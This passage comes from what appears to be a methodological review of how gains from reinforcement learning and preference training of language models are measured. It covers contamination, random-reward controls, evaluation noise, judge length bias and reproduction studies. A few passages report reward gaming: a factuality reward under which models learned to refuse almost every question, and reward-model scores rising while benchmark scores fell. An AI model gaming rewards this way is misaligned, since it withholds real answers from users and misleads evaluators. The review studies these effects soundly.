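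This supports the contamination account for at least some questions, but the study counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include any question the model had newly learned to solve. One of its two main "contaminated" tests is MinervaMath, where Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete only 0.37% of questions when given the first 60% of each. If Qwen hadn't memorized those questions, something else must explain why random or wrong rewards raised its score on them. On LiveMathBench, the model improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards, which Yan and colleagues themselves attribute to better formatting and existing ability.

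*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, covers all three explanations and describes the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Contamination probably accounts for much of the gain on MATH-500, since the gains on newer tests were much smaller. But random rewards have also helped on problems that no model had seen, so contamination can't be the only reason they work.

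### Training on the test task

Training on the test task, meaning the same kind of problem and often the same format, can prepare a model well for a test even if it has never seen the questions. This isn't cheating, and it can teach a real skill, but it confounds comparisons between models that have had different amounts of it. Midtraining often includes such training.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, followed one model, OLMo 2 7B, through its pretraining and midtraining. At many points, they trained copies with correct or random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems. At the end of the main pretraining phase, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards added 79.5 points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens from a midtraining mix with more task-focused data, the model solved 13.5%, and random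 rewards added 26.8 points on average. Memorized test questions can't explain the larger gain from random rewards because the problems were new, and architecture and size can't explain it because they stayed the same. The mix introduced several kinds of data at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

The team also trained both versions on identical solutions with identical random rewards. When the solutions came from the midtrained version, that version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. The effect of the same uninformative training therefore depended on what the model had already learned. In another test, the team replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%.

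Random rewards didn't reliably raise the score. Over 12 midtraining checkpoints, their average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. A null control therefore needs several seeds and the same starting checkpoint as the run it checks.

These results also limit what we can conclude from a null control. Ettinger and colleagues used random rewards to check for contamination in Olmo 3 and found no gains, which is reassuring. But if scores had risen, contamination would have been only one possible cause. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, a later midtraining checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B gained from random rewards on generated problems.

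Preference data can also provide practice on the test task. In the study by Djuhera and colleagues, for example, coding pairs raised Llama's HumanEval score. The improvement is real, but coding practice may have produced it whether or not the preference labels were good. Training on the same prompts and responses with uninformative labels would help separate the effect of practice from the effect of the labels.

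### Different training runs fix many of the same problems

A paper may support its claim about data by showing which problems the model learned to solve, but other training might have taught the model to solve the same ones. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 reinforcement learning and distillation runs, most of them released by different groups. Eight started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, including one trained on spurious rewards. Duan tested them on up to 1,532 competition problems, with 64 attempts per problem, and focused on problems that the starting checkpoint had solved in fewer than 10% of attempts.

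To measure agreement, Duan split the runs from one checkpoint into two halves, averaged the gain on each problem within each half, and calculated the correlation *r* between the halves. A standard formula then estimates the reliability of the average over all runs, and its square root is the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach:

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad \text{noise ceiling} = \sqrt{R}$$

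For both checkpoints, the correlation between the halves was about 0.68, which puts the ceiling at about 0.9. Different groups had improved many of the same problems, even though they used different data and algorithms. The correlation between the two checkpoints' average gains was only 0.25, or about 0.31 after correcting for noise, so which problems improved depended heavily on the starting checkpoint.

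DeepSeek built its distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so the two share their pretraining. The low correlation must therefore come from later training, mainly SFT on long reasoning, or from the test conditions. The distilled model could write about ten times as much per answer, and this may have changed which problems it could solve.

The agreement concerns averages over several runs. In a single run, the shared pattern explained only 28% or 36% of the variation in gains, depending on the checkpoint. Sampling noise explained another 5% to 7%, and the rest was specific to the run. The dataset could explain some of that remainder, but so could the algorithm or the random seed. A list of newly solved problems is therefore weak evidence that a dataset helped, unless other runs from the same checkpoint failed to solve them.

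### Gains in a model that nobody trained

A score can appear to rise without any training. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B as it trained on its own solutions to mathematics problems, mostly through SFT. As a control, they put an untrained copy through every step of the evaluation. This control is narrower than training on random rewards, because it includes the noise in the test but none of the effects of training.

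In the second of two evaluations on 200 problems from MATH-500, the frozen model solved six problems it had missed in the first and missed nine it had solved, even though it always chose the most probable token. The main reason was that servers process many requests together, which slightly changes the calculations. When the team sent requests one at a time, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4.

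Repeated sampling doesn't remove the problem if the measure is badly chosen. Researchers sometimes count a problem as a new ability if the original model never solved it in, for example, 128 attempts and the trained model solved it at least once. By this rule, the frozen model gained the ability to solve 7 of 25 problems. This can happen by chance, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 28% chance of failing all 128 attempts, and then a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128.

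Requiring two successes removed all seven false gains, but one comparison is too few to measure a null. Every training run in the study had begun with a fresh evaluation of the untrained model, so the team already had 11 such evaluations, enough for 110 ordered comparisons. Across these comparisons, the stricter rule still produced false gains in 5.8% of cases. Xu and colleagues found that even four evaluations could give a misleading estimate, while nine gave a stable one.

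They therefore pooled the 11 evaluations into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and tested statistically whether the trained model solved each problem more often. When they held out each frozen evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model, the test found no gains, but it could still detect real ones. Among 22 problems the original model almost never solved, training on a stronger model's solutions improved 8 to 11 of them, while self-training improved at most two. The same self-training method changed overall accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points with three seeds, so a paper with one run could have reported either success or failure.

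### When the judge likes longer answers

Answer length can distort a score in either direction. In the same study, the model that learned from a stronger one also picked up its wordiness, and the share of answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. As a result, the most effective method appeared to do the most harm.

When another language model judges the answers, extra length can instead raise the score, because such judges often rate longer or more elaborately formatted responses higher. If the chosen responses in a preference dataset tend to be longer, the trained model will probably write more, and its score may rise for that reason alone. Even a slight difference between the chosen and rejected responses can have a large effect, as the section headings did in the delta learning experiment.

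*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from preference training rather than mathematics. It describes training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with a reward model and two algorithms, then testing it on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length adjustment.

| Model | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4 | 59.4 | 3,147 |
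| After GRPO | 72.2 | 77.1 | 1,756 |
| After DPPO | 79.9 | 80.9 | 2,003 |

GRPO raised the win rate by only 2.8 points before adjusting for length but by 17.7 after, because the model's answers became much shorter. The starting model's longer answers had inflated its score, which hid most of the improvement. The adjustment also cut DPPO's lead over GRPO about in half, from 7.7 points to 3.9. Both algorithms used the same data, but length could distort a comparison between two datasets in the same way if they lead to answers of different lengths.

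The adjustment doesn't cover everything that may raise a judge's score, such as headings, lists or a confident tone. A reward model can also have its own biases. Later in the DPPO run, the reward rose from 51 to 70 while the AlpacaEval scores fell.

### A null control for preference pairs

Almost all the evidence from random rewards, shared gains and frozen models is about mathematics, and most of it is about reinforcement learning. For preference pairs, the closest equivalent to a random reward is a random label. A coin toss decides which response in each pair is labeled "chosen", while the prompts, responses and amount of training stay the same.

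A theorem in *ROPO* (2024) shows what such labels do to DPO. If people prefer one response with probability *P*, and someone swaps a share η of the labels, the best model under DPO prefers it with probability

$$P_\eta = P + (1 - 2P)\,\eta$$

Suppose *P* is 80%. Swapping 10% of the labels lowers the learned preference to 74%, and swapping 30% lowers it to 62%. Swapping half of them lowers it to 50%, where the labels carry no information. Swapping every label lowers it to 20% and teaches the opposite preference, so it isn't a null control.

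It is unclear whether DPO would produce large gains from random labels, as GRPO did from random rewards. Unlike GRPO, DPO has no clipping and doesn't sample new responses during training. With random labels, the expected loss for a pair is lowest when the model's relative preference between the two responses stays where it started. Training could still change the model, because both responses can become more or less probable together, and the model can memorize the random labels over several epochs.

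Most experiments with swapped labels stop before 50%, the point at which the labels would carry no signal. *PLC-DPO* (2026) and *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) both stop at 30%. In the latter, a model trained with SFT won 47.7% of comparisons on a planning task. DPO raised this to 83.0% with 10% of labels swapped and to 79.6% with 30% swapped. By the formula, the labels carried half as much signal at 30% as at 10%, yet most of the improvement remained. DPO may need only a weak signal, or much of the improvement may not have depended on the labels. A run at 50% would distinguish between these explanations.

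Other results suggest that labels do matter. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that swapping 40% of labels reduced how often a DPO model favoured the better response in a pair from 63.6% to 55.2%. Guessing would give 50%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that the quality of generated answers also dropped quickly when labels were swapped, though its swaps depended on features of the responses and weren't purely random.

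A few studies have fully randomized the human signal in the training data. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) includes a run on fully shuffled moral judgments to check a method that trains a model's internal representations. The control in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) is closer to ordinary preference data. It tests a form of SFT that gives more weight to the answers people preferred. The control randomly reassigns these weights among the answers to the same prompt, ten times for each of four combinations of model and dataset.

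Training on the real preferences improved the model's ability to tell preferred answers from others more than training on any of the 40 random versions did. If the real weights were no better than random ones, they would come first among 11 in all four settings only about once in 14,600 times. But training on the real preferences also made human-written answers less probable under the model, and every random version lowered their probability at least as much. Without the random versions for comparison, a reader could have attributed this side effect to human preferences, when uneven weights alone produced it.

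Shuffling the labels tests only part of what a preference dataset contributes. It keeps the same responses but marks the worse one as chosen half the time, which both removes the contrast between chosen and rejected responses and lowers the average quality of the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues attribute most of DPO's success to the quality of the chosen responses. A second control could pair responses of equally high quality, which would remove the contrast without lowering that quality.

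Training on random labels can't show whether a preference for length raised the score, because randomizing removes that preference along with everything else in the labels. In *Learning Where It Matters*, swapping 10% of labels at random lowered a DPO model's accuracy on preference pairs from 63.3% to 62.3%, while swapping 10% according to length lowered it to 51.7%. To test whether length explains a dataset's success, a researcher could mark the longer response in every pair as the chosen one. If a judge then rates the trained model as highly as one trained on the real labels, the judge's score is not evidence that the human preferences helped.

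## What happened when others re-ran published results?

Other researchers can check a paper's result in three ways even if the paper reports no null control. The simplest is to re-evaluate a released model, which tests the score but not the training. Re-training the model with the released data and code also tests whether the published recipe is complete and whether a second run gives a similar result. Repeating the experiment on another base model tests whether the claim holds beyond the original one. A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. None of them can confirm that one preference dataset is better than another unless the re-run includes both.

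### Re-evaluating released models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated models that had learned mathematical reasoning through reinforcement learning or SFT, so their findings apply to preference data only by analogy. Four of the models started from the same checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On AIME 2024, a contest of 30 questions, all four scored lower than their developers had reported:

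| Model | Reported score | Re-evaluated score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| OpenRS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 |

One more correct answer out of 30 adds 3.3 points, so chance has a large effect. The team evaluated nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, and the scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024. (The paper calls this a standard deviation, but for 30 independently sampled answers a standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, so 15 is probably the full range.) Other conditions mattered too:

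| What varied | Largest change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks tokens | 15 |
| Top-p, which limits the choice to the more probable tokens | 8 |
| Computing cluster | 8 |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 |

Many changes were smaller than these extremes. DeepSeek's distilled model scored 26.6 with both evaluation programs, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2 with one and 17.7 with the other.

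Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.3 on the team's own machines and 11.3 on a rented cloud service, even though both used identical software and the same type of processor. A paper that copies its baseline from someone else's table and measures only its own model could therefore show a gain or loss of several points even without any training.

Prompts had less predictable effects. Omitting the chat template (the markers that normally surround a user's message in a chat model's input) lowered scores, especially for instruction-tuned models. But on MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored higher with a prompt of meaningless placeholder text than with the team's own mathematics prompt.

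A model can score lower on re-evaluation than its developers reported and still have improved through training. Hochlehnert's team also compared each trained model with its starting checkpoint, problem by problem, averaging over several seeds. The OpenRS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, showed no significant improvement. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL improved significantly on many tests, even though their AIME scores were 6 to 7 points below the published ones. Reinforcement learning also significantly improved Qwen2.5-Math base models, but often by about as much as Qwen's own instruction tuning had. Many of the gains from reinforcement learning shrank on the newer AIME 2025, while those from supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces held up better.

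The first version of the re-evaluation paper found no general loss of variety in models' solutions after reinforcement learning, but the version published in October 2025 reports a small one.

### Starting scores that were too low

A reported gain can also be too large because the starting score is too low. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. In most of them, the starting model's score was well below the score published by its developers or in a standardized evaluation. They suggest several causes, including poor prompts, unsuitable temperatures, short output limits and programs that failed to find the answer in the model's text. They compared published scores and did not run the models again.

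One of the seven is the *Spurious Rewards* paper, which put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Another is Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem. They reported a starting score of 36.0%, and the standardized evaluation gives 51.7%. Subtracting the higher starting scores from the published results leaves these gains:

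| Model and training | Stated start | After training | Stated gain | Re-measured start | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct rewards | 49.4 | 78.5 | 29.1 | 64.3 | 14.2 |
| 7B, random rewards | 49.4 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 64.3 | 6.5 |
| 7B, rewards for a boxed answer | 49.4 | 63.2 | 13.8 | 64.3 | −1.1 |
| 1.5B, one training problem | 36.0 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 51.7 | 21.9 |

Correcting the understated baseline removes about half of the gain from correct rewards and all of the gain from rewarding the format. Correct rewards still beat random ones by 7.7 points, because both runs started from the same model and the starting score cancels out. An understated baseline is therefore a much bigger problem for the claim that training helped than for the claim that one dataset or reward beat another.

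The main claim in the single-problem paper also holds whatever the correct starting score was, because training on one problem and training on 1,209 problems both gave a MATH-500 score of 73.6%. The tie is less surprising if both runs mainly taught the model to present its answers properly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain most of the gain from some of the single problems and a similarly large part of the gain from the full set. They also raised the score by 27.4 points using only a training term that encourages varied output, with no reward for correct answers.

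A reader of the essay objected that the gains left in the table may be too small, because they combine a starting score from one evaluation with a final score from another, and a better evaluation might have raised both. Prabhu and coauthors agreed that re-evaluating every model in one setup would be better, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers' trained models had not been released. They also cited two other papers that had reported 63.6% and 64.8% for the 7B model, which makes 64.3% a credible starting score. The essay and the standardized evaluation are not fully independent, since Prabhu is an author of both.

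Wu and colleagues found that an understated baseline and contamination both contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH-500. These two problems can also reinforce each other. Contamination raises the score a model can reach, while a poor prompt or a short output limit lowers the score it gets. When both occur, training can produce a large gain just by removing what kept the model from giving answers it had already memorized.

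### Scoring both models in the same way

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) avoided the problem of mixed evaluations by generating new answers from released models and scoring each answer twice. Programs that grade mathematics often look for the final answer inside a marked box. On a science question, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B" in plain text, while a version of it trained with reinforcement learning put B in a box. Both were right, but a program that looked only for boxes marked only the second correct. Over 500 such questions from ARC-Challenge, the trained version's gain over the base model was 30.6 points when only boxed answers counted and 9.8 points when answers in either form counted.

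Across four trained 7B models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0. By this measure, 82% of the gain came from answer format. The share was still 77% when language models read the answers instead, without knowing which model had written each one. In a 32B model trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the grading programs to tests that their makers had not used them for, so 82% is not an estimate of the error in published results. On mathematics tests, the base and trained models both boxed about 96% of the answers that the second program could read, and the format gain was close to zero. Unread answers therefore probably don't explain the low MATH-500 baselines, unless those papers' prompts led the base model to box its answers less often.

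### Re-training five factuality methods

Finding out whether a published recipe works a second time requires re-training the model, not just re-evaluating it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) re-trained models with five methods for reducing false statements. Of the five, FLAME uses DPO, and FactAlign uses KTO, a related algorithm that learns from responses labeled good or bad instead of from pairs. The other three use reinforcement learning.

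| Method | What the team kept | What it changed or lacked | Published result | Reproduced result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Llama 2 70B, full fine-tuning, published prompt sources | Both reward models and the judge | Biography score 5.6 above standard training; 51.2% of comparisons won | 2.6 above; 37.7% won |
| FactAlign | Three rounds of training, batch size | General-domain preference data | F1 up 24.8 | F1 down 2.64 |
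| KnowRL | Released SFT data, the paper's learning rate | Stopped after 150 reinforcement learning steps | Final reward about −0.1 | −0.64 |
| FactGRPO | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, released SFT data, learning rate | 11% of the training steps, a small adapter instead of full fine-tuning | Biography precision up 21.2 | Up 1.1 |
| FAITH | Llama 3 8B, four of five stages | The final retrieval stage, most of the reinforcement learning prompts | Precision up 1.20 without the final stage | Up 0.33 |

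Precision is the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports, and F1 combines precision with the number of supported claims. Amatya and colleagues conclude that none of the five results fully reproduced, but the reasons differ.

FLAME comes closest to testing preference data. It first trains the model with SFT on its own answers to factual questions, then with DPO on pairs ranked partly by factual accuracy. The comparison model had ordinary SFT and ordinary DPO. In the original paper, FLAME's lead on biographies was 4.8 points after SFT and 5.6 after DPO. In the re-run, the lead was 0.7 after SFT and 2.6 after DPO. DPO lowered both models' biography scores in both studies, though by less with the factual pairs. The two DPO runs in each study started from different checkpoints, so neither study isolates the effect of the pairs. Training the ordinary SFT checkpoint on the factual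 pairs would have isolated it.

The re-run did not support FLAME's other claim, that improving factuality doesn't reduce helpfulness. FLAME won only 37.7% of comparisons with the standard model. The original reward models were unavailable, so the team had the 70B SFT model judge its own responses for helpfulness. This may have produced worse preference pairs, but with one run and a newer judge, it's impossible to tell whether that explains the result.

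In re-evaluation, the released FactAlign model beat its starting checkpoint by 2.68 points (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 4.15), but the re-trained model scored below its starting checkpoint. The likely reason is that the re-training left out the general-domain data. In the original paper, leaving out those data also eliminated the gain, with a change of −0.41. This suggests that the gain came more from the data and less from the algorithm. Re-training with those data could have confirmed this, but it is unclear whether the original team released them.

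A re-run reproduced KnowRL's accuracy gain, even though the trained model gave fewer correct answers than the starting model. KnowRL reported that accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 1.92% to 4.56%. Amatya's team tested the released model on 500 questions and found a rise from 2.00% to 5.71%. This measure counts only the questions a model attempts. The starting model attempted 449 and got nine right, while the trained model attempted only 35 and got two right.

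Re-training KnowRL also depended on details that differed between the paper and its code. The released settings had a learning rate ten times the one in the paper, and every run with them ended with the model refusing almost every question. So did runs that skipped the initial SFT. The reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, attempting an answer earns an average of

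$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

which is less than 1 unless *p* is above two thirds. A model that knows few of the answers therefore earns more by declining. With the initial SFT and the paper's learning rate, refusals during training stayed near 0.2%, so the result depended on both the starting checkpoint and the recipe.

Amatya and colleagues' results for FactGRPO and FAITH are weaker evidence about the original claims, because they trained both on a much smaller budget. They wrote to all five original teams about discrepancies between papers and code, but only the FAITH team had replied by the time the study appeared. The FAITH team supplied the missing data for the final training stage too late for the experiments, and confirmed that it had lost that stage's settings for Llama 3. The stage matters because FAITH's published gain averages about 10 points with it and 1.20 points without it.

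### Five methods on one base model

The same team then repeated all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a new base model for all but FactGRPO. No method clearly improved on the untrained model. After the team removed irrelevant claims, the only significant gain that was not an artifact was a 0.017 rise in FactGRPO's F1 on biographies. FAITH's precision on biographies also rose significantly after this removal, but only because its answers had shrunk to almost nothing.

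Two of the methods did serious harm on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Testing the models after SFT alone shows which stage was responsible:

| Method | TruthfulQA before training (%) | After SFT | After SFT and the final training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 41.6 | 43.1 | 42.4 |
| KnowRL | 41.6 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 41.6 | 23.6 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 41.6 | 16.5 | 17.0 |

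Almost all of the damage came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The reinforcement learning stage that followed changed accuracy by no more than 0.7 points. FAITH's SFT data consist of short answers to quiz-like questions, and training on them cut the average length of the model's biographies from 274 words to 3. Someone who saw only the final model might have blamed reinforcement learning.

The methods may still be useful, since the team trained each model only once, with small adapters and often a reduced budget. The measurements were also fragile. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers, a larger change than any of those methods produced. Because each method kept its own data and algorithm, the comparison shows how whole recipes perform on one base model, not which dataset is best.

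### Re-tests of preference data

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) re-ran one of the founding experiments in preference training, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The original experiment trained a reward model on people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, then used it to train a language model with PPO. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* rebuilt this process using four random seeds and open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and documented more than 20 details that an implementation has to get right. As in the original, larger models gained more. The 2.8B and 6.9B models outperformed a 1.3B model that OpenAI had released.

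This result strongly supports the training method, which worked on a different family of base models. The experiment used only one preference dataset, so it does not test whether OpenAI's human comparisons were better than other data. The win over OpenAI's model doesn't show this either, because the winning models were larger and had different pretraining.

Sun and colleagues came close to re-running Zephyr by training its SFT checkpoint with DPO on relabeled UltraFeedback responses. Their large gain supports the original claim that these data improve this checkpoint, but the same procedure did not improve Pythia-6.9B. Neither result shows how UltraFeedback compares with another preference dataset.

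Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, re-examined claims about data in reinforcement learning, including the claim that one example can work as well as a whole dataset. They attribute the conflicting conclusions to how well the model is already matched to the task. When a tiny dataset performs as well as a large one, the result may therefore reflect the base model's ability more than the quality of the few examples.

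Most of the failures in these re-runs have causes other than poor data. The seven papers in the essay had doubtful baselines, a new evaluation did not reproduce OpenRS3's score, KnowRL's measure rewarded not answering, and the FactGRPO re-run used a ninth of the original training. Data are the likely cause only for FactAlign, which lost its general-domain preference examples, and for FAITH's three-word biographies, which came from SFT data. A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence against a preference dataset unless the re-run also trained the same checkpoint on another dataset.

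Few studies have made that comparison on a new base model. Djuhera and colleagues tested TuluDPO against other datasets outside the Llama 3.1 family, and Liu and colleagues compared the original and relabeled HH-RLHF data on two open models. Even these papers don't report repeated training runs, which would show how much the results vary between seeds.

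## How should an experiment isolate the effect of a dataset?

To isolate the effect of a dataset, researchers have to train models themselves, change only the data between runs, and repeat the runs often enough to tell a real difference from chance. Comparing models that other groups have released takes much less compute, but it can give the wrong answer even with a large sample.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used both approaches to test whether reinforcement learning on one kind of task improves a model on others. They studied tasks with verifiable answers, so their results apply to preference data only by analogy. They first compared 18 released models with their starting checkpoints. Models trained only on code gained an average of 15.4 points on mathematics, while models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2. Taken at face value, these averages would mean that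 training on code improves mathematical performance more than training on mathematics does.

But the released models also differed in starting checkpoint, algorithm and settings. Three of the five code models came from one project, Absolute Zero, which trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their coding scores changed by −6.3, +30.1 and +25.0 points, so an average for "code data" depends heavily on which starting checkpoints the sample includes.

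Hu and colleagues then trained three models from a single checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They used the same settings and 40,000 problems for each model, with one trained on mathematics, one on code and one on other subjects. This time, training on mathematics improved performance on code more strongly and consistently than training on code improved mathematics. In both studies, most gains were on tasks similar to those a model had trained on. Comparing released models was enough to show that broad pattern, but it gave a misleading picture of which data improve which skills.

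### The checkpoint, the prompts and the pairs

Every run should start from the same weights, after the same SFT. The starting weights matter more for preference training than for SFT. In experiments with political opinions, Liu and colleagues repeated their training from the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of three models. Results from the two starting points differed by an average of only 2 percentage points after SFT alone, and by more after DPO or GRPO.

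The other factors that have to match depend on the question. A comparison of complete datasets can let them differ in size and topic, but a claim that one has better labels or responses requires the same prompts and the same number of pairs in both.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, an early comparison of many preference datasets, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same model on 14 of them. The main comparison kept the datasets at their very different sizes, so its ranking includes the effect of size. In another, they capped each dataset at 60,908 pairs, which removes most of the advantage of size. They concluded that better preference data brought the largest improvements, followed by the choice of algorithm, but the order came out this way partly because they tried 14 datasets and only two algorithms. Even if datasets and algorithms varied equally in quality, the gap between the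 best and worst of 14 datasets would be about three times the gap between two algorithms, on average.

*DCRM* includes a much more closely matched comparison, between two datasets with the same 60,000 prompts and the same two responses to each, one from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. In one dataset, a reward model picks the chosen response, while in the other, the chosen response always comes from Gemma, the stronger model. The reward model preferred Gemma's response about 70% of the time, so the datasets differ only in the labels on roughly 30% of the pairs.

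| Starting checkpoint | Test | Reward model picks | Gemma always chosen | Effect of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AlpacaEval | 14.13 | 13.26 | +0.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 20.01 | 10.31 | +9.70 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Arena-Hard | 10.55 | 6.68 | +3.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 13.61 | 14.94 | −1.33 |

The reward model's labels helped the newer Llama far more than the older one on AlpacaEval, but helped only the older one on Arena-Hard, another test in which a language model compares answers. Even a perfectly matched pair of datasets can therefore show four different effects across two checkpoints and two tests. These are single runs, so some of the variation may be chance.

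### Taking a preference dataset apart

Matching also lets researchers find out which part of a dataset matters. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divided preference data into annotations, instructions (the prompts) and response pairs, and varied each part separately. Every run applied DPO to the same checkpoint, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT. Language models scored the responses from 0 to 9, and the scores determined the pairs.

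To study annotation, the team kept the prompts and the number of pairs the same and changed only the scoring model's instructions. Asking the model to score one response at a time, without detailed guidelines, gave an average of 43.45 over five benchmarks. The most elaborate method, which compared two responses using guidelines written for each task, gave 40.33. Both were well above the 34.03 the checkpoint scored before DPO.

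With the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores held constant, training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. This supports Pan and colleagues' emphasis on the chosen response. Another experiment shows that datasets can match on a summary statistic and still have different effects. Two datasets each took half of their responses from the model being trained and half from other models. When the model's own responses were always the chosen ones, the trained model averaged 23.37 on three benchmarks. When they were always the rejected ones, it averaged 15.88, slightly below its 16.87 before training. A mixture of the two arrangements reached 29.39.

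The result for prompts is harder to interpret. He and colleagues found that prompts whose five responses received similar scores, with a variance of at most 1.5, made better training data than prompts with a variance above 3. But for five whole-number scores, a variance of at most 1.5 means the highest and lowest are at most 3 apart, while a variance above 3 means they are at least 4 apart. The team separately found that pairs with a gap of 4 or more were 5.42 points worse than pairs with a gap of 2 or 3. The apparent effect of the prompts may therefore come partly from the gap between responses.

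Finally, the team combined its improvements one at a time, using 14,000 pairs at every step:

| Preference data | Average | Arena-Hard | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 34.03 | 13.8 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary pairs | 40.37 | 30.2 | 24.1 |
| + simpler scoring | 42.15 | 33.8 | 24.4 |
| + moderate gap between scores | 42.60 | 33.8 | 25.9 |
| + higher-scoring responses | 43.96 | 35.4 | 25.9 |
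| + mix of own and other models' responses | 44.61 | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| + prompts with similar scores | 45.68 | 38.9 | 26.4 |

The last step gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of prompts, 1.07 points, because the gaps between scores were already controlled. The full set of changes produced a gain of 5.31 points over ordinary preference data, which neither the base model nor the number of pairs can explain.

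The split between the steps is less certain, because it depends on their order. If two filters remove mostly the same bad pairs, whichever comes first will seem to produce nearly all of their combined gain. For the same reason, the table can't show whether the parts reinforce one another, as the team says they do. Testing that would take a factorial design, which trains on every combination of old and improved parts. With three parts, this needs eight runs instead of four, but every run contributes to the estimate for every part, so the standard errors (the typical errors of the estimates) are half as large. He and colleagues also confirmed their main results with another source of prompts and another scoring model, but not with another starting checkpoint.

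### One shared recipe or a tuned one for each dataset?

Someone also has to choose the learning rate, β and the number of epochs, and researchers disagree about how to do this fairly. If λ stands for these settings, a shared recipe λ₀ measures

$$Y(b, d_1, \lambda_0) - Y(b, d_0, \lambda_0)$$

and separate tuning measures

$$\max_\lambda Y(b, d_1, \lambda) - \max_\lambda Y(b, d_0, \lambda)$$

Wang and colleagues found that a shared learning rate can favour the wrong pretraining data. They argue for tuning the settings separately for each dataset and comparing the datasets at their best. In their experiments, rankings depended most on the learning rate and were fairly stable when the batch size changed.

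Nezhurina and colleagues compared pretraining datasets using the same recipe for each. They argue that tuning the recipe for each dataset would mix the effect of the data with the effect of the effort spent on tuning. But they warn that "holding a component fixed does not make it neutral". Their shared tokenizer may represent some subjects or languages more efficiently than others. They had tuned the recipe on C4 and FineWeb-Edu, so it may suit those datasets better than the rest. Their results therefore measure the effect of replacing one dataset with another under this recipe, and the team doesn't claim to show the best that each dataset could achieve.

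Trying more settings on one dataset than on another biases the comparison. Suppose the settings make no difference and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A team that tries ten settings on its own dataset and reports the best score will overstate its result by about 0.9 points on average. If it tries only one setting on a rival dataset, its own will appear about 0.9 points better on average, even if the two are equally good. Giving every dataset the same number of tries removes most of this advantage, and re-running each winning setting with new seeds removes the rest.

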